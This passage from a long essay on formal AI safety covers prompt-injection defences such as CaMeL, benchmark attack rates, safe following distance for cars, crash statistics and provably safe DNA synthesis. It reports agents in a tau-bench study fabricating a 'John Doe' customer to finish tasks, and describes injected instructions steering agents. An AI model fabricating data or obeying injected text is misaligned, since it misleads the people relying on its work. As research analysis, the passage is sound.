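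They also proved that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, every such system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data violates the property. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for trusted instructions and another for data that the receiving agent's privileged model never sees.

To test it, they extended AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, to systems of several agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. They set no policies, so these figures concern only changes to the sequence of actions. They had proved that using CaMeL in each agent is unsound, so the low 0.2% rate probably reflects how few of the benchmark's attacks used the weakness. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

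### Checking a plan in advance

Because the privileged model writes the whole program before anything happens, software can check the program before running it. CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, turns each program into a finite-state machine and uses a model checker, a tool that searches every path through such a machine, to look for violations. One of their examples comes from a team that responds to cyberattacks:

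Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host, isolation)).

The rule forbids the agent to cut a computer off from the network without approval. CaMeL alone would discover a missing approval only when the program reached that step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. CaMeLoT finds it before the first tool call and returns the offending path to the privileged model, which can add the missing step. It can also check liveness properties, which Schneider's monitors cannot enforce:

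Always(open(ticket) ⇒ Eventually(closed(ticket))).

To keep the search finite, CaMeLoT assumes that any loop may repeat or end at any point. It may therefore reject a safe plan, but it doesn't miss violations that occur only after a certain number of repetitions. Some rules can be checked only when the program runs. In the request about Bob, for example, whether the recipient may read the document depends on which address the quarantined model finds.

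These rules are written in temporal logic, which few hospital managers know, so CaMeLoT can use a language model to translate a plain English request into a rule. A conventional program then rejects any translation that is malformed or refers to a tool that doesn't exist, but it can't check whether a well-formed rule means what the user intended.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents, identifies this translation as the field's main bottleneck. Its clearest evidence comes from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for such problems. GPT-4o's output was well formed 96.1% of the time but matched the meaning of the reference answer only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. For translations into temporal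 logic on open-ended tasks, the review found no study with a semantic error rate below 10%.

The review rates its certainty about the Planetarium figures as "Very Low", the bottom of a four-level scale, because they come from one benchmark in a narrow domain. The figures are also for GPT-4o, an old model, and concern planning problems rather than safety rules. GPT-5.5's more recent results at writing specifications for VeriContest follow the same general pattern.

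### The cost in completed tasks

An assistant that refuses everything is secure against prompt injection, so testing a defence means counting completed tasks as well as successful attacks. *AgentDojo* (2024) provides 97 realistic tasks, such as paying a bill, and 629 test cases in which the data contains an injected instruction. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark".

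*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a less favourable rerun of CaMeL's released code, using an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the assistant completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack and 195 of the 629 with one. With SecureClaw's own defence, it completed 59 and 356 respectively. The adapter may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, and the comparison comes from a rival, so the rerun is better evidence of CaMeL's security than of how much it reduces task completion.

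Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo makes defences like CaMeL look better than they are. By their count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require an assistant to change its plan after reading something. They wrote 60 longer tasks that all require this. For example, an online purchase might need a login code that arrives by email halfway through. The table shows some of their results with GPT-4o.

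| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the model | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| DRIFT, which starts from a plan and checks later changes | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the other three models in the main comparison. This resembles Schneider's limiting case of a rule that permits no runs. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, so the result doesn't represent everyday use. Missing policies may also explain part of it. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on these tasks because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks.

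CaMeL's guarantee still conflicts with these tasks, because it depends on fixing the plan before the assistant reads anything untrusted, and the tasks require the assistant to act on what it reads. An instruction to enter a code may be part of a genuine purchase or part of an attack, and its origin alone may not show which. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers who openly accept this trade-off. Their designs deliberately limit an agent's actions so that it can't carry out arbitrary tasks. Such designs may suit a hospital whose assistant handles the same few requests every day.

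### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

The systematic review's other main finding is that blocking an agent's unsafe actions doesn't ensure that it completes its task safely, even when nobody is attacking it. Many safety systems check each action and refuse the bad ones, on the assumption that the agent will then do the task safely. In one experiment the review cites, a checker stopped 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules.

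In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on τ-bench, which simulates customer service with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow written procedures, such as verifying the customer's identity before changing a booking. The team compared an agent that called tools directly with two that planned each action and submitted it to a checker, which in one case also had the company's rules. They tested each arrangement with two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and ran every task three times, for 2,970 episodes in total. An automatic audit then classed each completed task as safe or unsafe.

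| Model and setting | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, checker with rules | Completed safely, checker with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The 94% comes from GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. Sah and colleagues report that after a refusal, agents failed to find a permitted way to continue nearly 85% of the time. The agents with checkers also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

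The share of tasks completed safely (SSR) was close to zero without a checker, and adding one left it there or raised it slightly. The table therefore doesn't support the review's wording of the finding, "Enforcement reduces SSR". The experiment shows only that blocking failed to make these agents both safe and useful. The review again rates certainty in the finding as "Very Low", since nobody has replicated the figures.

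The checker was also another prompt to the same model, with no proof that it was correct, and it missed violations that a conventional program might have caught. In one retail episode without a checker, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up an account under the name John Doe with the postcode 12345. The simulation accepted this, and the agent completed the task. The audit found fabricated data of this kind in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes.

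A proved checker would enforce its rules reliably, but the agent would still have to find a permitted way to reach the goal. According to the review, Agent-C helps by preventing the model from generating a forbidden tool call and making it generate a permitted one instead. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Enforcement therefore doesn't always reduce task completion, although this result also needs replication.

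To stop agents from inventing customers, Sah and colleagues propose that software reject any identifier that doesn't appear in an earlier tool result. CaMeL already tracks the history of each value, but its labels would need different rules for this purpose. In CaMeLoT, any constant that the privileged model writes into its program counts as trusted, because the system is meant to stop outsiders from supplying values. If the model wrote a made-up customer number into the program, the number would get the most trusted label.

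## Safe following distance for cars: a consequence written as a formula

PocketFlow's and CaMeL's rules concern files, tools and labels, so an agent can obey all of them and a patient can still be harmed. For a few kinds of physical harm, such as one car running into the back of another, engineers can write the harm itself into the specification.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. RSS aims to ensure that a self-driving car never causes an accident. They ruled out guaranteeing that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot ensure that none of them hits it, and a rule against getting into that position would keep the car in the parking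 lot. RSS formalizes one interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

### The minimum gap

The simplest RSS rule covers a single lane in which nobody reverses. The rear car must stay far enough back to stop in time if the front car suddenly brakes hard. The formula uses six quantities:

- vr and vf are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
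- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car will accelerate during the response time.
- bmin is the least the rear car will brake after that.
- bmax is the most the front car will brake.

In the worst case, the front car brakes at bmax and stops after vf²/(2·bmax). The rear car accelerates throughout its response time, covering vr·ρ + a·ρ²/2 and reaching a speed of vr + ρ·a. It then brakes at only bmin and needs another (vr + ρ·a)²/(2·bmin) to stop. The gap has to make up the difference between the two stopping distances:

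d = max(0, vr·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (vr + ρ·a)²/(2·bmin) − vf²/(2·bmax)).

The proof must also rule out a collision before both cars have stopped. RSS assumes that bmin is smaller than bmax, so once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on. The gap may widen at first if the front car starts faster, but after that it can only shrink. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula covers both cases.

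Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², bmin = 4 m/s² and bmax = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 m during its response time and 60.5 m while braking, and the front car covers 25 m. The minimum gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

Suppose the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s². It needs 80.7 m to brake instead of 60.5 m, so the minimum gap is 76.7 m. If the program still uses the dry-road value, it will keep a gap of 56.5 m, about 20 m too short. In the worst case, the rear car will hit the stationary front car at 11 m/s, or about 40 km/h. The proof is still valid, because it covers only the case where the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more. In Zave and Jackson's K, S ⊢ R, the program still satisfies S, but K is false.

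A wet road would probably reduce the front car's maximum braking too. If that fell from 8 to 6 m/s², the minimum gap would be 68.3 m, still about 12 m more than the program keeps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different parameters for rain, ice and snow, but the car then has to detect how slippery the road is.

### From a gap to a driving rule

A safe gap now doesn't prevent a collision later, so RSS also defines a "proper response" to a gap that has become too small. For ρ seconds, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a. It must then brake at bmin or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

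The proof works by induction, starting from a moment when the gap is safe. If the gap later becomes unsafe, then by the definition of d, a car that responds properly from the first unsafe moment will either regain a safe gap or stop without a collision. In both cases, the gap is safe when the car next drives normally, so the argument repeats. The proof therefore covers a drive of any length, much as the single-step proofs for seL4 cover runs of any length.

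Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the definitions to sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians. They prove that if every car on a multi-lane road responds properly, no two cars will collide. A car has to respond to many others at once, but it can work out a limit on its acceleration for each of them and obey the lowest. The proof would fail if the rules also required a car to speed up whenever another approached quickly from behind, because it might then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front.

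*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked version of the argument for movement along the lane, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion. It also describes a way to turn the verified model into Python code while preserving the guarantee. Monitors derived from the model then measure how closely simulated cars match it, which can expose some false assumptions before anyone drives the car.

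### Why a collision can be formalized

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes RSS as more about breaking safety down into concrete conditions that engineers can check than about how to drive safely. This is possible for driving because the rule needs only two speeds, a gap and four parameters, the equations for braking distance are well established, and people agree that a collision is bad and can usually tell whether one has happened. The hospital's scoring program had none of these advantages. Its effects depended on clinics, bus routes and doctors' habits, and people could disagree about what the score was for.

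People have also designed lanes, brake lights and traffic laws to make drivers predictable, much as engineers built the lift shaft to make the lift predictable. Where nobody can list the relevant variables in advance, a proof would need a far more general world model.

Even on the road, people agree only up to a point about what counts as bad. RSS requires a car to avoid an accident only if it can do so without causing another. Suppose a lorry is heading straight for a car, and the car could escape by scraping a parked van. Most people would want it to scrape the van. A rule that required this would have to rank accidents by how bad they are, and that ranking can't be derived from the mechanics of braking.

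### Sensors, pedestrians and blame

The formula assumes that the speeds and the gap are known, but a real car has to estimate them. If its sensors report a gap of 60 m when the true gap is 50 m, the program will not brake, because 60 m is more than the safe distance of 56.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat such errors as a statistical problem. They propose that at least two independent systems detect every object, and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensors to a standard of one death per billion hours. This estimate depends on the systems failing independently, and fog might impair a camera and a laser sensor together. The case for the whole car's safety would therefore combine a proof about its decisions with a measured error rate for its sensors.

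Other road users can also break the assumptions. If the front car hits a fallen tree, it will stop faster than any brakes could stop it, and the rear car may hit the front car despite having kept the distance proved safe.

For pedestrians, RSS specifies who has priority and how quickly a person might move. On a residential street, a car must be able to stop at least 50 cm from a person standing still. This figure assumes the person takes half a second to respond and speeds up and slows down at no more than 2 m/s². At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out too late for that and the car hits them, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that "the vehicle is not responsible".

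A car could kill a five-year-old who ran out at that crossing without violating RSS. RSS is a consequence property because it concerns collisions between physical objects, but it rules out only accidents for which the car is to blame. Many parents would consider that a poor substitute for a guarantee that nobody gets hurt, but no car that moves at a useful speed could offer that guarantee, and human drivers don't offer it either.

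### Who chooses the parameters

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters, because each one determines what a driver may assume about everyone else. A larger bmax makes it less likely that the front car will brake harder than assumed, but it also requires the rear car to keep further back. If bmax were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every car in front as already stationary. The gap in the example would grow from 56.5 m to 81.5 m, and the researchers say traffic could not flow normally under this rule.

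The engineering association IEEE published a standard on the subject, IEEE 2846, in 2022 and approved an amendment in 2025. The standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, which developers must consider in their safety models. The IEEE working group's slides, *Overview of P2846* (2022), illustrate the idea with the question of whether a driver approaching a pedestrian would allow for the pedestrian suddenly jumping sideways into the road, or would rely on experience of what pedestrians usually do.

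Developers still need values for the assumptions, and a companion document from IEEE (2024) recommends ways to find them, update them as a situation develops and check the choice against what the safety model does. The IEEE working group warns that compliance with this document "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system". Experiments can show how hard cars brake, but the most extreme braking a driver should have to allow for is partly a decision about how much risk to accept in exchange for faster traffic.

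### Counting crashes

A company can also support a claim about consequences by letting its cars drive and counting the crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that this could not show in advance that a car is safe enough. They put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving and thought society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing a rate of one per billion hours takes at least a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. Even that may not be enough, since a car that exactly met the standard would have about a 37% chance of finishing the test without a fatal accident. The test would also have to be repeated after any change to the driving software.

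The weaker claim that a car is safer than human drivers takes much less driving to test. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The newest peer-reviewed comparison it lists, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues divided crashes into eleven types and calculated human rates from state records of mileage and police-reported crashes. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

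Waymo applies the same methods on its website to newer data, which covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. The first column of figures below shows how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
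| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's count, using the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events. They don't cover uncertainty in the human figure or errors in the comparison itself. For example, Waymo raises the human injury figure because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The benchmark also excludes freeways, doesn't account for the time of day and comes from cities with little snow. It includes drunk and tired drivers, so a sober, attentive person would be harder to beat.

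An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research organisation, also found a large reduction in crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in four cities. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that the study covered 50 million Waymo miles and that results varied from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also criticised the federal system that monitors automated vehicles.

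Rear-end crashes show how avoiding blame differs from avoiding harm. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. In Waymo's own data, injuries from front-to-rear crashes fell by 48%, the smallest significant reduction for any crash type. An RSS rule about following distance applies to the car behind, so it does little to protect a Waymo passenger when a distracted driver hits the car from behind. Waymo's totals include that passenger's injury because they count crashes regardless of fault.

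Insurance claims come closer to measuring blame, since a third-party liability claim alleges that the car's side was responsible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent than for the overall driving population, and 90% less frequent than for recent cars with modern driver-assistance features.

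Counting crashes has an advantage over proof because it doesn't require engineers to model every hazard. The count includes crashes caused by slippery roads, misread sensors and careless pedestrians, even if no engineer anticipated those causes. But it describes past journeys, made with several versions of the software, and may not predict how the next version will drive in a snowy city. Waymo doesn't rely on the count to approve new software. It makes a separate safety case before each release and uses crash data afterwards to check that its process is working.

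A lower total also doesn't settle whether the remaining injuries are acceptable. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025) quotes the objection that a drug company can't avoid the rules for trials by arguing that some patients would have died of cancer anyway. A total also covers only the outcomes that someone chose to count. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that crash statistics omit the dangers Waymo cars create when they pass school buses, park in bicycle lanes or block emergency vehicles. If an ambulance arrives late because a taxi blocked it, neither Waymo's figures nor the RSS formula includes the harm to the patient.

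### The dispute over provably safe cars

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, used RSS to answer critics who think proofs are useless for physical systems in messy human settings. In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, he proposes a layered safety case for a car. A verified kernel would run the software, engineers would measure how often the sensors fail, and RSS would define safe driving. A neural network could do the driving while a simpler, verified program blocked any action that broke the rules.

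Manheim wrote that if all cars followed the rules, they would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". A commenter named Oliver called this obviously false, since the road might be slippery, the software might misread the road's layout, and pedestrians don't follow RSS. Manheim replied that he meant accidents the car *causes*. Oliver pointed out that the sentence said "have", and doubted that either of them cared about responsibility for its own sake. Manheim corrected the sentence. Oliver was right about the original wording. RSS's proof that there will be no collisions holds only if everyone keeps to its assumptions, and the difficult part is whether real roads satisfy them. The corrected claim is much easier to defend, but it depends on a definition of "cause". Another commenter asked who causes a crash on oil that leaked from an overturned truck, or on ice that the city failed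 to salt.

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argued more generally that a car will meet things its designers never considered, such as new kinds of personal transport, and that nobody can guarantee it will recognise them as unfamiliar. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". He suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", with progress measured by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim agreed about the open world and added the phrase to his title, but maintained that his narrower claim about cars still held.

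One commenter also doubted the verified program that blocks bad actions, expecting it either to restrict the car so much that it drove badly or to allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim answered that most of the rules amount to limiting speed, which is easy to check, though he agreed that this was the most challenging part of his plan. RSS supports his answer for following distance, which can be checked with a single line of arithmetic, but junctions and obstructed views require many more assumptions.

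Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author on provably safe AI, supported the approach but wanted it to cover much more. He listed ten ways criminals or AI systems might profit from controlling self-driving cars, including killing a passenger for money, delivering explosives, and blocking roads to extort a payment. He wanted manufacturers to provide computer-checkable certificates showing that the car meets overall safety criteria at every level, from its software to its place in society.

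Manheim thought that engineers could formalize many of these cases. For example, verified hardware and software could keep a tampered-with car from starting. But he did not want a car that won't run because its passenger is guilty of an unrelated theft. If a system counts as safe only when nobody can do anything bad with it, he argued, the only safe AI would be a "universal dictator" able to control every outcome. He would leave explosives and pathogens to separate systems for detecting terrorism.

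A car can keep a safe following distance while carrying a bomb across a city, so it is reasonable to leave that danger to separate systems. But those systems would need their own specifications, and a passenger's intentions are much harder to write as a formula than the distance to the car in front.

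## The DNA synthesis machine and the attempt to specify harm

Intentions also matter for machines that make DNA. A researcher developing a vaccine can send a laboratory a sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, and a synthesis machine will build the molecule. Most sequences are harmless, but a few could help somebody start an epidemic. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed that "DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety".

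They imagined terrorists using a very capable AI system to design a virus, paying a laboratory to make it, and releasing it from drones. They wanted a check at every stage, so that the design software, the chips it runs on, the factory that sells the chips, the synthesis machine and the drones could not act without a proof that the action was safe.

### Provable contracts

The checks would be "provable contracts", secure hardware that controls a device and lets it act only if the action meets a formal specification. Software would come with a proof that it obeys the rules, and the hardware would check the proof before running the software. Because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs, nobody would have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof.

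The rules would sometimes need to change, so Tegmark and Omohundro also propose "meta-contracts" that control how people create and amend other contracts, for example by fixing a voting procedure. If somebody opened the machine to rewire it, sensors would detect the intrusion and erase the cryptographic keys inside. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that attackers could exploit such defences to disable machines. Their list of unsolved problems includes proving that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack.

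### A rule the machine can check

Suppose a laboratory gives its machine a rule about customers and sequences. Let q be the sequence ordered, c the customer's credential, L a list of dangerous sequences, and θ a limit on how closely an order may resemble anything on the list. The rule is:

make(q, c) ⇒ c is valid, and similarity(q, t) < θ for every t in L.

This is a containment property because every term in it is a string or a number that the machine can handle. An engineer could prove that the control software obeys it, much as Moon and Varshney proved that PocketFlow calls only the tools on a list. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) lists machines that provably cannot make "certain pathogens" among the easier goals for this kind of research.

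The laboratory wants something else to be true:

make(q, c) ⇒ nobody comes to harm because the laboratory made q.

This is a consequence property, and the machine's states include no people. The DNA is a permitted channel, like the number the dose program prints.

The rule differs from the requirement in several ways. A valid credential shows that the customer holds the right key, but not what the customer plans to do. The list contains only sequences that experts already know are dangerous. The similarity check compares strings of letters, whereas harm depends on what a molecule does in a body. The machine may therefore refuse a harmless order that resembles a listed sequence, or accept a dangerous one that nobody has listed.

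Similarity is a proxy for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may match people's judgements of harm in normal situations but stop matching them once somebody optimises against it. This is Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A screening rule that works well on a year of ordinary orders might do much worse against a customer who is trying to get round it, particularly one using an AI system that can design new molecules.

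Omohundro has since described a stricter rule, under which the machine makes only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. If A is the set of approved sequences, the rule is:

make(q, c) ⇒ q ∈ A.

The board could sign each approved sequence cryptographically, and the machine would check the signature. This rule errs towards refusal, so an unknown danger stays blocked unless the board approves it by mistake. It also delays harmless research, since a new vaccine component would have to wait for approval.

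The stricter rule still doesn't define harm. The board has to decide which sequences are safe, and the proof only ensures that the machine follows the board's decision. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal to drug regulation, in which a company must "prove" to government experts that a drug meets safety standards. But that kind of proof consists mainly of giving the drug to people in clinical trials and measuring what happens, not of deriving the result from axioms. A provable contract could make a regulator's decision much harder to evade, but the regulator would still need trials to decide whether a drug is safe.

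### World models, specifications and verifiers

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more ambitious aim, which they call Guaranteed Safe AI. Their 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee of safety built from three parts:

- a world model, which predicts the effects of the system's actions;
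- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model lets the specification refer to consequences. Without one, engineers can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. The formula for a safe following distance between cars already has all three parts, and the braking equations are its world model.

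One of the paper's examples is a system that screens orders for DNA and other biological molecules. The specification requires it to reject sequences that somebody could use to make pathogens or toxic chemicals, and to accept those likely to benefit human health. The world model describes how a molecule's structure relates to disease. For each sequence, the system would verify that the risk of harmful uses is below a cautious limit, which is much harder than checking an order against a list.

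Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows the two ends of each scale and one level in between.

| Part | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Level 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
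| Safety specification | None | Level 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Level 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Level 4: an automated search for inputs that make the system fail | Level 10: a proved limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can stop after a finite time and state how much of the system's possible behaviour it has left unchecked. At level 9, the true probability of failure is never higher than the verifier's figure, as long as the world model is right.

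The rule about listed sequences could score well on two of these scales, but its specification is only at level 3. A conventional proof would put its verifier at level 9. Its world model would be close to level 5. The proof would need no model of biology, because the rule is not about biology and should hold whatever the molecules do once they leave the machine, but it would still depend on assumptions about the machine's hardware.

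The verifier cannot use a level 5 world model to check that nobody comes to harm, because almost any molecule is poisonous in some possible world. It would need a model of the actual world, including human bodies and what customers might do. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest that the model could instead allow for a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier could check the specification against all of them. This resembles the "havoc" assumption in the PocketFlow proof. It is cautious, but if the set includes customers misusing anything they can, the verifier will reject many useful orders.

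### The conditional guarantee

Suppose a verifier proves that a screening system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, according to its world model. Suppose also that the experts who examined the model are 95% confident that it is adequate. Let S mean that nobody comes to harm and M that the model is adequate. Then

P(S) = P(S | M) × P(M) + P(S | not M) × P(not M).

The proof gives no information about P(S | not M), the chance that all goes well if the model is wrong. All that anyone can be sure of is

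P(S) ≥ P(S | M) × P(M) = 0.999999 × 0.95 ≈ 0.95.

The assured safety is therefore about 95%, even though the proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million if the model is correct. The actual chance of harm could be lower than 5%, because the system might be harmless even if the model is wrong. Improving the proof's limit to one in a billion would add less than a thousandth of a percentage point to the guarantee. Raising confidence in the model from 95% to 99% would add four points, but would require a better understanding of the biology.

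Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation for a system that runs for many steps. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and somebody has proved that the system meets its specification according to the model for n steps, then it will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Here ε must be an upper bound on the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has made no errors so far. If ε is one in 100,000, the guaranteed minimum probability of no errors is about 90% after 10,000 orders and about 37% after 100,000.

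One suggested remedy is to deploy a system for a limited period and verify it again before extending its use, which keeps n small. Another is to monitor the system for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a trusted backup. Both suit a car, which can slow down as soon as its sensors disagree. They help less with DNA synthesis, because a harmful effect might appear months after the laboratory ships the order.

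The model can also include uncertainty about itself. Where nobody can assign a probability to something, the model can use a set of probability distributions, and the verifier can require the specification to hold for all of them. Widening the set makes it more likely to contain the truth, which raises P(M), but also makes the specification harder to satisfy.

Malicious customers make ε hard to estimate. A laboratory might compare the model's predictions with experiments on thousands of ordinary orders and find few errors, but an attacker would look for orders on which the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same argument against relying on tests alone, since an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. The argument applies equally to a world model checked only by testing.

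The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI explicitly allows for limits on probability, so some critics have been unfair in treating it as a promise of certainty. The thesis of Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple set out at ARIA, a British public research agency, also calls for a measurable limit on the chance of failure. Critics answer that a 1% limit would be little reassurance for a synthesis machine, since an attacker needs only one failure. That is a good reason to demand a very low limit, but the limit can be no more reliable than the model it is based on.

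Stating the assumptions openly is still useful. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers in other safety-critical industries have to list the premises of their safety calculations so that regulators and the public can challenge them. A biologist could read a world model and object to a particular claim about toxicity, which would be much harder to do with a neural network that had only been tested.

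### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The subtitle of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) They support this claim with Gödel's completeness theorem, which concerns theories written in first-order logic, a standard formal language. Let T be a set of axioms and φ a statement. The theorem implies that

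if φ is true in every model of T, then T ⊢ φ.

A "model" here is any mathematical structure in which the axioms are true. It follows that if φ has no proof, it is false in at least one model. Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AI system may find it.

The argument works if T describes the whole machine. A computer has a finite number of states, so in principle an engineer could list them all and check whether any reachable state breaks the rule. If none does, the list is a proof, although it might be far too long to write down.

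Failing to prove that a molecule is harmless doesn't show that it would harm people. Suppose a theory T describes the synthesis machine completely but contains nothing about human biology. No proof from T could show that a given molecule is harmless, because T is also true of imaginary worlds in which people are allergic to it. The molecule may still be harmless in our world. Adding biology to T would rule out more of the imaginary worlds, but somebody would first have to discover the biology.

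Omohundro has also made a more modest version of the argument, which is that if a system really guarantees a safety property, a proof exists and is worth making explicit. This is true if "guarantees" means that the property follows from an accurate description of the system. But people rely on many things, including most medicines, because long experience suggests they are safe, even though nobody has a description from which their safety follows.

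### Critics of the synthesis machine

The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* took the proposal to mean that the machine would have to verify that each sequence was safe for humans, and said this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists still don't know what much of the genetic material found in people does. Other critics have pointed out that simulation is still very limited. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus can take years to have its full effect.

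Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic judge of which sequences are safe. They wanted a machine that nobody could force to produce anything outside an approved list. This answers the objection to the machine. But the critics had not misread the paper, which states that AI systems for biochemical design would not produce designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Approving a list of sequences does not prove them safe. The objection also still applies to the screening system in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which is supposed to predict harm from molecular structure.

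Some critics went too far by claiming that the only way to predict a virus's effects precisely is to simulate the whole body. Omohundro pointed out that a proof can sometimes avoid simulation altogether. Take a weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting point and moving at speed v. Its total energy is

E = mv²/2 + kx²/2,

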